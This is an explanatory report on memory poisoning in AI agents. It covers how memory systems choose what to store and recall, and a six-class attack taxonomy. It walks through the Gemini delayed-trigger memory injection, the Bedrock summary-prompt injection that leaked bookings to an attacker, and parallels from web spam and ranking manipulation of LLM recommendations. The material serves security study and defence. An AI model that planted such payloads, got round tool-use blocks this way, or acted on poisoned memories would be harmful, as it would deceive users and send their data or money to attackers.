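# How attackers exploit what AI agents save and recall

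## How does an AI agent decide what to save and what to recall?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools to carry out tasks for a user, such as reading e-mail, searching the web, editing files or making payments. The model retains nothing between sessions because its weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed during use, and its context window, the text it can process at one time, starts afresh in each session. Developers therefore add a separate store for agent memory, which is information the agent keeps outside the model's weights and can use in later sessions, such as a user's preferences, a supplier's address or the steps of a job that went well.

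Agents still need such stores despite longer context windows. In *Mem0*, a paper on the memory system of that name, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argued that months of conversation outgrow any window, and that a model can easily miss one fact among hours of other talk. Stores also reduce how much a model has to read. In *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company behind Mem0 reported that rereading a whole history takes more than 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per question on common tests, while reading a few selected memories takes fewer than 7,000.

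An agent reads far more than it can usefully save, and over time it saves more than it can usefully reread, so it has to select both what to save and what to recall. A selection rule is whatever makes either choice, such as a written policy, a model's judgement, a score or a similarity ranking. Anyone whose text the agent reads can try to tailor that text to the rule. This gives attackers a way to attempt memory poisoning, which means causing an agent to store false or hostile material that affects its later behaviour.

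### One fact, from writing to use

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li et al., 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, divides the life of a memory into extraction, updating, retrieval and utilisation. Suppose the owner of a small shop has an agent that handles invoices, and in January types a supplier's bank details into the chat. When the session ends, the memory system extracts the details from the conversation, saves them as an entry and drops the small talk. In the updating step, it compares the new entry with older ones and may merge it into an existing record on the supplier or keep the two separate. In April the owner asks which account to pay for the March order. The system searches the store and copies a few entries into the context window (retrieval), where the model reads them along with the request and prepares the payment (utilisation).

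Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, write the same cycle as two functions:

M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t))

c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t))

M(t) is the state of memory after session t, and τ(t) is the record of that session. The function U covers everything a system does when it writes to memory, including consolidation. At the start of a session, the function ρ takes the user's new request x(t) and the memory from the previous session, and returns the recalled text c(t). The record τ(t) contains both the user's words and whatever the tools returned, so a web page or a stranger's e-mail goes through the same writing process as the user's bank details.

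### What starts a write

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

The simplest of the four channels for saving to memory is an explicit instruction. Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it without further reasoning. Dash and colleagues call this a direct write. In the other three channels, the model has to infer what to store.

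The system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions at the start of the context, may include a standing policy that tells the agent to save relevant or important information. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has roughly this kind of policy. Any incoming text can then lead to a write if the model judges that it fits the policy, and a word like "relevant" leaves the model a lot of room to decide. The shop owner therefore never needs to ask the agent to remember the bank details.

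Compaction replaces a long interaction with a summary when the context window fills up or a session ends. The summary goes into memory, and whatever it omits is lost unless another copy exists. In a small experiment with coding agents, *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) found that summaries dropped all ten harmless test facts at the first compaction, even when the facts were in the context at the time. A separate store delivered all ten through 138 compactions. A compaction prompt therefore helps determine what the agent saves, even if its developer didn't write it for that purpose.

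The last channel turns a finished task into a reusable skill. After an agent works through an unfamiliar job, recovers from an error or is corrected by the user, it may write up the steps for next time. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, does this, but OpenClaw does not. If the user asks for the write-up, Dash and colleagues count it as an explicit instruction, because the user's request triggers it rather than the model's judgement.

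This last channel also produces a different kind of memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, and experience memory holds records of past attempts and their outcomes. A skill, which belongs to procedural memory, is a set of steps that the agent loads and follows, so an error in it carries directly into the agent's actions.

### How six memory systems choose and store

Few developers build all this from scratch. Most published work on memory poisoning concerns a handful of ready-made systems, which handle a fact quite differently once a write begins.

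**Mem0** originally worked in two passes. First, a model read the latest pair of messages, a running summary and some recent messages, and extracted the facts that seemed important. Then, for each fact, the system fetched the ten most similar existing entries, and the model chose to add the fact, update an old entry, delete a contradicted one or do nothing. In April 2026 Mem0 dropped the second pass because updates and deletions had sometimes destroyed information that was needed later. The current version extracts facts in a single model call and only adds them. It also stores facts that the agent has stated, such as a confirmed booking, with the same weight as facts from the user.

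**A-Mem.** *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modelled on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping linked index cards. The system saves each interaction as a note containing the original text, a time, and keywords, tags and a description generated by a model. It then finds the nearest existing notes, and the model decides which to link to the new one. The model may also rewrite the keywords, tags and description of those neighbours. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) documents that the released code makes two model calls per write, one to build the note and one to handle links and rewriting. A-Mem therefore does little to filter what it saves, and the model's decisions are mostly about how to describe and connect the notes.

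In its survey of earlier systems, *Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes memory in **LangMem** as a tool that the agent calls explicitly to update something. The model uses its own judgement to select what to save, in the middle of other work.

**Letta** grew out of MemGPT, a design that borrows from operating systems and moves information between the active context and an archive. Letta has a small core memory that the model always sees, a searchable conversation history and an archive. In the configuration that Yang and colleagues tested, every finished session enters the conversation history, and a background process selects what to promote to the core or the archive. Promotion to the core matters most because the model then sees the entry without having to retrieve it through a search.

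**Graphiti**, the engine behind the memory service Zep, builds a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities (people, places or things) and whose connections are facts about them. It keeps raw messages, the entities and facts that a model extracts from them, and summaries of groups of related entities. *ElephantBroker* (2026) reports that each fact has four timestamps: when the system recorded it, when the system retired it, when it became true in the world, and when it stopped being true. For example, an old address can stay in the graph with the date it stopped being correct.

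Xia and colleagues at Microsoft designed **Memora** to separate what it stores from what it searches. A model proposes an entry with a short label, called the "primary abstraction", and a value that holds the details. The system compares the label with existing labels, discards matches below a set threshold, and asks a model whether any remaining entry concerns the same thing. If one does, the system merges the new details into it; otherwise, it creates a new entry. Extra tags called cue anchors provide other ways to find an entry. Microsoft's *Memora*, another account of the same system, says that labels are six to eight words long and that the similarity search never includes the value. Merging keeps the store small, with 344 entries per conversation on one test, compared with 651 for Mem0.

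These differences show up when a fact changes. Suppose the shop's supplier moves to another bank. The current Mem0 would keep both accounts as separate entries. Memora would probably merge the new account into the existing entry, and Graphiti could mark the old account as no longer valid. A-Mem would keep two notes, and the new note might change the old one's description. If both versions remain in memory, retrieval determines which one the agent uses.

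### Finding an entry by meaning

Most systems search by meaning and not by exact words. A model turns each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The query gets an embedding too. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows:

similarity = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

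The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The similarity can range from −1 to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. For a query (3, 4) and a memory (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For a memory (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

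Top-k retrieval then recalls the k stored entries that score highest for the current query. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard workflow across otherwise varied systems, and A-Mem as published follows it closely, usually with k = 10. Because the ranking is relative, a search returns k entries even if none of them is much use, unless the developer also sets a minimum score. An entry can also be close in meaning to the query without being true, current or appropriate to the task, and *Beyond Similarity* focuses on this gap.

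Newer systems add other signals. Mem0 used to rank by embeddings alone. It now runs three searches in parallel, for meaning, keywords and named entities, and combines the results. Mem0's migration guide for developers, *Platform*, also mentions signals about time. *RippleMem* (2026) also starts with a mixed search. A model then checks the evidence found so far and decides whether to continue, and from which entries. Memora's retriever can similarly rephrase the query, follow links to related entries or stop. Following a link can retrieve an entry that matches the query poorly.

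The amount of text that comes back varies a good deal. Yang and colleagues ran five of the six systems with these settings:

| System | What the store holds | What one recall returns |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | Linked notes | 5 notes, linked neighbours included |
| Graphiti | Messages, entities, facts | 10 facts |
| Letta | Core memory, conversation history, archive | All core memory in use, plus 5 results from each search |
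| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 20 facts |
| Memora | Facts, cue anchors, source episodes | 10 initial results, with source episodes and up to four search steps |

Some agents skip the ranking. HERMES copies a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so every entry in the snapshot is present whatever the user asks. OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. A model may rarely do so. In the coding experiments in *Delivery, Not Storage*, agents with a memory tool and a well-stocked store almost never used the tool unprompted.

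### Adding importance and recency

Relevance to the query is not the only reason to remember something. Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, populated a simulated village with language-model characters and gave each one a running log of observations. To choose what a character should recall, they added three numbers:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. A model rates the entry's importance from 1 (mundane) to 10 (very poignant) when the system writes it, and the rating stays with the entry. In the paper's examples, tidying a room got a 2 and asking someone out got an 8. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of village time since the entry was last retrieved, which leaves about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Each retrieval restarts this decay, so a recalled entry counts as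 recent no matter when it was written.

The three numbers have different ranges, so Park and colleagues rescale each to run from 0 to 1 across the entries in the store. The formula allows a separate weight for each part, but the researchers set all the weights to 1. The model receives the highest-scoring entries that fit in its context window.

The importance ratings also determine when a character "reflects". When the ratings of recent events total more than 150, a model poses broad questions about the latest hundred entries, retrieves entries relevant to those questions, and writes its conclusions back into the log with pointers to the entries behind them. These conclusions are then ranked for recall alongside other memories.

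The shop's agent can use the same score with k = 2. The values below are invented. The query is which account to pay for the March order. The store includes entry A, the supplier's account details, which came from the user; entry B, a note on the March delivery; and entry C, the owner's preference for short e-mails.

| Entry | Relevance | Importance | Recency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: supplier's account details | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
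| B: note on the March delivery | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| C: taste for short e-mails | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

The remaining entries all total less than 1.40. Top-2 retrieval recalls A and B, so the model gets the right account. C is almost irrelevant to the question but totals only 0.20 less than B, because the owner's e-mail habits came up recently. A new entry would need a total above 1.60 to replace B and above 1.70 to outrank A. The total does not reflect that A came from the user.

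It is not clear how widely current systems still use this formula. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) states that most retrieval-based memories do. The simulation literature fits that claim. *GATSim* (2025), a model of city traffic, adds recency and importance to several kinds of matching, and *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) keeps model-rated importance alongside a weighted recall score. General-purpose systems fit the claim less well. As Yang and colleagues describe them, A-Mem, Mem0, Graphiti and Memora retrieve by some mixture of meaning, keywords, entities and links, without an importance rating. Mem0 still judges importance, but earlier, when the model chooses which facts to extract.

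### Three measures of success

An attack on memory has to get through several selections, so one success rate cannot describe it. The attacker's material contains a payload, the part meant to change the agent's behaviour. A planted memory is a stored entry that comes from that material. Write success is the share of attempts in which the attacker's meaning ends up in the store. Retrieval success is the share of later queries for which the agent recalls a planted memory. End-to-end success is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. For the shop, the write would succeed if a false account number entered memory, retrieval would succeed if the agent recalled that number when the owner asked about the March order, and the attack would succeed end to end if a payment went to the wrong account.

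Papers measure writes, retrieval and behaviour differently and reuse each other's abbreviations. Yang and colleagues call write success ISR, and they count an entry even if it preserves only a fragment of the payload's meaning. Their retrieval measure, RSR, covers every session after the attack, including those in runs where the write failed. They measure behaviour with BRT, the share of all later tasks on which the agent carries out the attacker's aim, and BR, the share of runs in which it does so at least once. If an agent obeys on one of twenty later tasks, BR counts the whole run as a success, while BRT counts one success in twenty tasks.

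Dash and colleagues use ASR for how often an attack succeeds in writing to memory, whereas elsewhere it usually refers to whether the attack achieved its final aim. Their RSR measures later behaviour, and only among the attempts in which the write succeeded. If 60 of 100 attempts leave a planted memory and the agent later acts on 30 of those memories, their RSR would be 50%, while end-to-end success over all attempts would be 30%.

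## How does exploiting that decision differ from giving the agent orders?

Suppose a criminal wants the shop's agent to remember a false account number for the supplier. The criminal could send an e-mail telling the agent to save the number. This is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text an AI system reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. The criminal could instead send a notice that gives the false number as the supplier's current bank details. The notice doesn't ask the agent to do anything, but if the agent's policy is to save important business information, it will probably save the number.

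The command works only if the agent takes orders from a stranger's e-mail. The notice can work on an agent that never takes such orders, because it exploits the selection rule instead. Even if a developer trained a model to ignore every command in incoming mail, the notice would still get through because it contains no command.

The attacks also differ in how long their effects last. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes the threat analyst David Kasabji as saying that prompt injection typically loses its effect when a conversation ends, whereas memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards". An attacker can still use prompt injection to poison a memory, as with the command in the e-mail.

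### A false statement with no instruction

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested something close to a pure attack on selection by adding false statements to an agent's memory. The test used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. In one example, the user has 20 playlists on a music service, and the planted memory is a short exchange in which the assistant says there are 15. Each question had three such exchanges, which repeated the false answer in different conversational settings. The exchanges contained no instructions or triggers, and a model wrote them in one pass without tuning them against the search. They made up 1.2% of the store, and the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

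Karunanidhi argues that a false entry can't be distinguished from a true one by its wording. To catch it, a filter would need the right answer, and if that were available, the agent would hardly need the memory. An injected command, by contrast, has a recognisable form because it is an instruction addressed to the model.

This experiment mainly tests recall. It assumes that the attacker can write to memory through an untrusted channel, such as a web page the agent reads, and can guess what the user will ask. The false statements ranked highly in the search because their wording resembled the questions. Whether a model would have chosen to save them is a separate question, and the answer depends on the write channel.

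### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues sort attacks on agent memory into six classes, tie each to one of the four write channels, and label each by signal strength. A strong-signal attack contains wording that a classifier could detect in the raw text, such as "save" or "from now on". A weak-signal attack has no such wording and reads like legitimate content. The channels and signal labels in the table are theirs. The last column is this report's addition and applies the distinction between obedience and selection to their descriptions.

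| Class | What the attacker supplies | Write channel | Signal | Mainly exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | A command to remember something | Explicit instruction | Strong | Obedience |
| Conditional command insertion | A command to save something once the user gives an expected reply | Explicit instruction | Strong | Obedience |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | One claim, repeated until a summary treats it as important | Compaction | Strong | Selection, sometimes with commands |
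| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false fact of a kind the policy covers | Standing policy | Weak | Selection |
| False precedent insertion | An invented record of a successful task | Standing policy | Weak | Selection |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task with a harmful step that the agent writes up as a skill | Finished task | Weak | Selection, sometimes with obedience |

The false bank notice would be a policy-conformant fact injection. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that describes re-entering a password at a certain site as standard procedure. The agent saves this as network policy because it looks like useful knowledge about the user's workplace.

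An attacker who plants a false precedent exploits the format of experience memory. They write a log that records a task, an approach and an outcome, as the agent would for its own past work, and include a step that serves their own goal. In the example from Dash and colleagues, a log describes how someone set up a data pipeline by fetching its configuration from an address the attacker controls. If the agent stores the log as experience, it may fetch the same file next time.

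In skill-procedure insertion, which almost the same log illustrates, HERMES saves the steps as a skill. When HERMES revises a skill, it treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so later versions can build on the harmful step. This class of attack can also involve obedience, since the attacker may first have to get the agent to carry out that step during the original task.

Dash and colleagues label compaction poisoning a strong-signal attack, but it exploits a selection rule, since the summarising model treats repetition as a sign of importance. Their test material repeats each claim at least three times in different words and spreads the copies across sections so no single copy stands out. The most obvious versions use commands. Others put the claim in policy lines or footnotes, and the best-disguised blend it into the surrounding prose, which leaves little for a classifier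 to find. An attacker can also make the material long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context window.

The distinction between commands and facts is also imprecise, because the same sentence could belong to either class. Dash and colleagues list statements about what the user prefers or requires among the marks of an explicit command, yet one of their policy-conformant facts is an e-mail stating that the user requires the agent to skip authentication steps.

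### Two demonstrations with orders

The security researcher Johann Rehberger gave a clear example of an attack on obedience, described step by step in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Google's assistant Gemini could save facts about a user through a memory tool. It generally refused to use sensitive tools while it processed untrusted text, but Rehberger got around this by delaying the command. The OECD listed the attack in an AI incident monitor in February 2025, under the title *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*.

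The user asked Gemini to summarise a document about Albert Einstein. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini include a request in its summary to save certain facts if the user's next message contained one of a few common replies. The summary ended with a friendly question that invited such a reply. When the user answered, Gemini treated the answer as the user's own instruction and called the memory tool. The trigger words included both "yes" and "no", so refusing would also have triggered the save.

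The saved facts included an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. Rehberger then asked Gemini for the user's age to confirm that the attack had worked end to end. The facts didn't need to be plausible or useful because the attack never relied on Gemini's judgement of what was worth saving. Dash and colleagues' term for this kind of attack is conditional command insertion. Google rated both the likelihood and impact of the attack as low. Gemini showed a notice when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have spotted the change. SafeBreach (2026) reports using the same delay in its own research on Gemini, again to get past a block on immediate tool use.

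Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, aimed its commands at a different part of the system. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which the team published in October 2025, describes an attack on a travel assistant it built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making AI agents. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and the service adds that summary to the system instructions for later sessions. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

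The attacker first persuades the user to give the assistant a link to a web page about national parks. The page contains hidden instructions for the model that writes the summary. They imitate the layout of the summary prompt so that they seem to come from the developer and not from the conversation. The page also includes an invented exchange that repeats the instructions, to make the model more likely to keep them. The user sees only an ordinary answer about parks, because the hidden text is unrelated to the question and the assistant leaves it out.

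The summary did include the instructions, under an invented topic heading. When the user returned a few days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to an address the attacker controlled. Unit 42 used Amazon's default prompts and left Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter against prompt attacks, switched off. Amazon replied that turning on Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy provides effective protection. The demonstration shows what can happen in a minimally protected agent, but it provides little evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

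In the Bedrock attack, the commands had to get into the summary before they could affect later sessions. The default prompt asks the model to record user goals and assistant actions, but it also tells the model never to forget any detail. A model that follows this rule will keep much of what it reads. The attack therefore relied on the model obeying commands to get through a selection step that was already permissive.

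### Orders that must also pass selection

Many attacks on memory have this mixed form. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that plants a directive and waits until the user asks for something related, such as sending an e-mail. The agent may then follow the directive, for instance by adding the attacker's address to the message. This can only happen if the recalled text contains the directive, and the memory system may have summarised it, merged it with something else or deleted it to make room for newer entries.

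Yang and colleagues found that agents often stored orders they had not carried out. They added instructions to a tool result and let each memory system process the session as usual. In 93 runs per system, agents carried out the attacker's aim in that same session 21% to 25% of the time. At least a fragment of the payload entered memory in about 98% or more of runs on four systems, and in 61% on Mem0.

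Mem0 is the most informative case because it extracts facts instead of keeping most of the session. Yang and colleagues used a second model to tune the payload for each system by trial and error, aiming to change the agent's later behaviour. On Mem0, tuning raised write success from 61% to 77% but lowered the share of runs in which the agent acted immediately from 21% to 10%. This supports treating entry into memory and immediate obedience as separate targets, even when one payload has to deal with both.

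The distinction is less clear inside the model. Dash and colleagues point out that a language model processes everything as one sequence of tokens, with no structural boundary between instructions and data. The model also cannot reliably trace a statement to its source when the context mixes user messages, web pages and tool results. It can therefore follow a sentence that a person would read as information, or include a command in a summary as if it were information.

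A stored claim that a certain site is the standard place to enter passwords is phrased as a fact, but an agent that recalls and believes it will act much as if someone had ordered it to use that site. Dash and colleagues account for this by counting a write as successful if the stored entry carries the same directive for behaviour as the attacker's target, whatever form the original text took. The distinction between obedience and selection is therefore more useful for describing how material gets into memory than for predicting what it will do later.

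Some attacks on selection don't need a false statement. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that observes harmful events and writes its own rules to prevent them. The attacker causes a real harmful event, and the defence learns a rule that keeps blocking the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of availability. The agent writes the damaging rule itself through its normal learning process, and the attacker only chooses what it learns from.

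### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's access determines which of the agent's decisions they must influence. Someone who can write directly to the store skips the decision about what to save and only has to get the agent to recall the entry. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumes this access. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026), it optimises planted entries so that a trigger in a later query retrieves them. *MemPoison* (2026) criticises the assumption of database access on the grounds that attackers usually have only a chat window. But poor access controls can make the assumption more realistic. Unit 42 found that the automatic settings of a starter toolkit for Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore created a risk of one agent reaching another's data, including memory.

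Users of a shared memory can't edit the store, but what they type may become an entry that the agent recalls for someone else. MINJA, another attack in the survey by Lin and colleagues, uses only queries. It leads the agent through intermediate steps until the agent writes the malicious record itself, and Karunanidhi notes that the attacker gradually shortens the prompts so that the record survives the agent's storage policy. If each user has a separate store, attackers using this method mostly poison their own memories.

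An attacker who can only write a page, document or e-mail has less control. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who can't read or edit the memory, change the system prompt, speak as the user or observe the agent's reasoning, and who doesn't know which model it runs on. Such an attacker has to guess the selection rule from public documentation and typical behaviour. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) also studies hostile content that changes what an assistant remembers. This position is weak but the easiest to obtain, because agents read strangers' text as part of their work. In both the Gemini and Bedrock demonstrations, the user brought the hostile document to the agent.

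An agent's user can also put false material into its memory, intentionally or not. Lin and colleagues report an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made the agent rely on the claim less. A dishonest user could exploit the same effect against whoever runs the agent. For example, a customer might mention a made-up discount to a company's support agent, then ask for it a week later.

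### How security bodies define the problem

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, includes this problem as "Memory & Context Poisoning", entry ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry writes that it concerns hostile content that enters memory or context and that the system continues to trust. Under this definition, the content must persist, but it can get in by any route.

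The co-lead's main example is MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. A developer copied a software project, the agent suggested installing some missing packages, and the developer approved. The malicious payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and global configuration and influenced the system prompt in later sessions. The account suggests that the agent never had to decide the payload was worth remembering, so an outsider had gained something close to direct access to the store, with the agent's help. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, later removed user memories from the system prompt.

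Sotiropoulos (2026), a co-lead of the Top 10, says in the presentation *Agentic Security* that attackers use memory to "plant false knowledge, bias logic, or trigger hidden or risky behaviors". That wording covers attacks on selection as well as on obedience. The research organisation MITRE, which catalogues attacks on AI systems, uses a definition closer to giving orders. Its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* says that an attacker can prompt a model to add instructions or preferences to its memory. The false bank notice fits OWASP's category easily but fits MITRE's description less well, because the notice never asks the agent to remember anything.

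## What did search engines learn from websites that gamed their rankings?

People manipulated search engine rankings long before they attacked the memories of AI agents. Website owners control what their pages contain, and they have a reason to exploit the ranking rules because a place near the top can bring in customers. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2004) defined web spam as any deliberate attempt to give a page more relevance or importance than its true value justifies. Relevance is how well the text matches a query, and importance is how popular the page is regardless of the query. Search engines usually combined the two, much as some agents do when they recall memories.

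Websites that gamed their rankings were already a serious problem in 2004. On 12 March that year, seven of the top ten results for "kaiser pharmacy" on a major search engine had nothing to do with the pharmacies of Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider. The first result led to a site selling cheap diet drugs.

### Repeating the words people search for

Early search engines relied heavily on counting words. The standard measure, tf-idf, multiplies two numbers for each word in the query and adds up the results. Term frequency (tf) is the word's share of all the words on the page. Inverse document frequency (idf) is higher for words that few pages contain.

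In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, so its term frequency is 0.2. Four of the 40 pages in the collection contain the word, which gives an idf of 40/4 = 10 and a score of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the owner then uses keyword stuffing, typing "apple" six more times, the term frequency rises to 12/36 and the score to 3.3, although the page contains no new information.

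Spammers couldn't control idf, which depends on everyone else's pages, so they manipulated term frequency. Repeating one word helped a page rank for one query, while pasting in a whole dictionary helped it rank for many, especially rare queries that few legitimate pages matched. To get past filters that caught plain repetition, some spammers scattered their keywords through copied news articles. Search engines responded in part by discounting the places that were easiest to abuse. Meta tags, which hold keywords in a page's code where visitors don't see them, attracted so much spam that search engines gave them little weight or ignored them.

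Embedding search doesn't count words, but text worded like the query can still rank highly in it, as Karunanidhi's false memories did.

### How a link farm raises a page's score

Links gave search engines evidence from outside the page itself. PageRank, the measure that Google's founders introduced, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. On a web of N pages:

score = c × (score received through links) + (1 − c)/N

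Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor c is usually 0.85. The last term gives every page a small score just for existing. Link farms exploit this term because anyone can create more pages.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how much a spammer can gain. Suppose the spammer owns one target page and k fake pages. Each fake page links only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and no outside page links to the farm. If p is the target's score and f is the score of each fake page, then:

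f = cp/k + (1 − c)/N

p = ckf + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

p = c²p + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

Moving c²p to the left and dividing by 1 − c², which equals (1 − c)(1 + c), gives:

p = (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and k = 100, the target scores 86/(1.85N), or about 46.5/N. The average page scores 1/N if every page has at least one outgoing link, so the target scores about 46 times the average. A page with no incoming links scores only 0.15/N.

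The farm's 101 pages have a combined score of 101/N, which is exactly average for that many pages, but nearly half of it goes to the target. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score.

Two spammers can do better together. If each has 100 fake pages, and they link their target pages to each other instead of back to the fake pages, each target scores 86 times the average. Links from real sites also help. By the same formulas, a link that passes on as much score as an average page has is worth nearly seven fake pages. Spammers can get such links by posting on unmoderated message boards or getting into web directories.

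### Trust that starts from checked sites

In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed a ranking method based on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A human expert checks a small set of sites and selects the reputable ones as seeds. TrustRank then runs the PageRank calculation, but the baseline score that PageRank divides among all pages goes only to the seeds. Every other site can get a score only through a chain of links from a seed.

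If a link farm has no links from the trusted part of the web, the term (1 − c)/N becomes zero in both of the farm's equations. This leaves p = c²p, and since c² is less than 1, p must be zero no matter how many fake pages the farm adds.

Trust also weakens as it spreads. At each step, the calculation reduces it by the damping factor and splits it among the page's links, on the grounds that people choose each link less carefully when they add hundreds. Before damping, a page that receives half of one seed's trust and a third of another's scores 5/6.

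Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They ranked the sites by how much of the web they led to through links, removed those missing from the major web directories, and checked the top 1,250 by hand. They kept only 178 as seeds, because they also required each site to have a clearly identifiable organisation in control of its content, such as a government body, university or company.

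To evaluate TrustRank, the researchers divided all the sites into 20 groups by PageRank and made TrustRank groups of the same sizes. One of them, who had watched how experts at a search company identified spam, spent weeks judging a sample of 748 sites. In the second-highest PageRank group, almost 20% of the sampled sites were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none. But the top ten TrustRank groups included only 55% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of the sampled sites in those groups were spam.

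The method fails when a trusted site links to a bad one. A spammer can post a link on a reputable message board. Spammers can also set up a "honey pot", a set of useful pages with hidden links to spam, and wait for honest sites to link to those pages. In the researchers' seven-page example, a spam page with one link from a good page scored 0.13, while one of the good pages scored 0.12.

Another good page in the example scored zero because it had no incoming links and the expert hadn't chosen it as a seed. On the real web, more than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank couldn't separate the honest sites in that group from the spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this tolerable because such sites already ranked low. But an honest new site also starts with a score of zero and keeps it until a trusted site links to it.

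### Buying or borrowing a reputation

If links from reputable sites carry trust, spammers have a reason to buy them. Google's current spam policies prohibit buying links, giving goods in exchange for them, and swapping them on a large scale. Google allows paid links if the site owner labels them in the page's code so that they don't pass on ranking credit.

The policies also cover several ways to exploit a reputation that someone else built. A spammer can hack a site and add pages or hidden links to it. They can also buy a domain name after its owner lets it expire. Google's example is casino content on the former site of an elementary school. Or they can pay a respected site to host a page that has little to do with its usual content. This works because Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain.

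That presumption helps honest publishers, but it is hard to distinguish a partnership from a site renting out its reputation. Google's reviewers consider whether the host site supervises the content, whether the page names an author, and whether the same text appears elsewhere, but no single factor is decisive. According to a news report on Euronext, the EU found that the policy demoted news publishers' content when their sites carried material from commercial partners. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that from 30 August these penalties would no longer affect results for users in the European Economic Area. There, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that it builds its own ranking over time.

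More than twenty years after TrustRank, Google still combines automated detection with human review. Its policies list practices that it continues to fight, including keyword stuffing and link spam.

### From search results to AI answers

A generative search engine retrieves pages and has a language model write an answer from a few of them. Website owners now try to influence this process through generative engine optimisation, or GEO. *SafeGEO* (2026) describes GEO as an extension of search optimisation, in which owners rewrite content so that AI systems cite, summarise or recommend it as well as retrieve it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the governance of GEO, adds that a promoter can spread many optimised posts across platforms that AI systems often cite.

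Older tricks seem to work less well on search engines that use language models. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the retrieval stage removes traditional search spam, but text aimed at the model writing the answer still gets through.

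*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of text on product recommendations. The researchers gave four models the top ten Amazon results for a product and asked for a ranked list. The models largely kept Amazon's order, so the last item almost never moved up. The researchers then added text to that item's description and revised it, checking the model's ranking each time, until the ranking was close to the one they wanted. The most effective additions read like a shopper's reasoning or a customer's review. With the best version, the last item reached first place in 80.3% of trials and the top three in 86.6%. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, all since superseded. The researchers also gave the altered description directly to the model, so the test measured how the text affected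 ranking after retrieval, not whether a search would have found the item.

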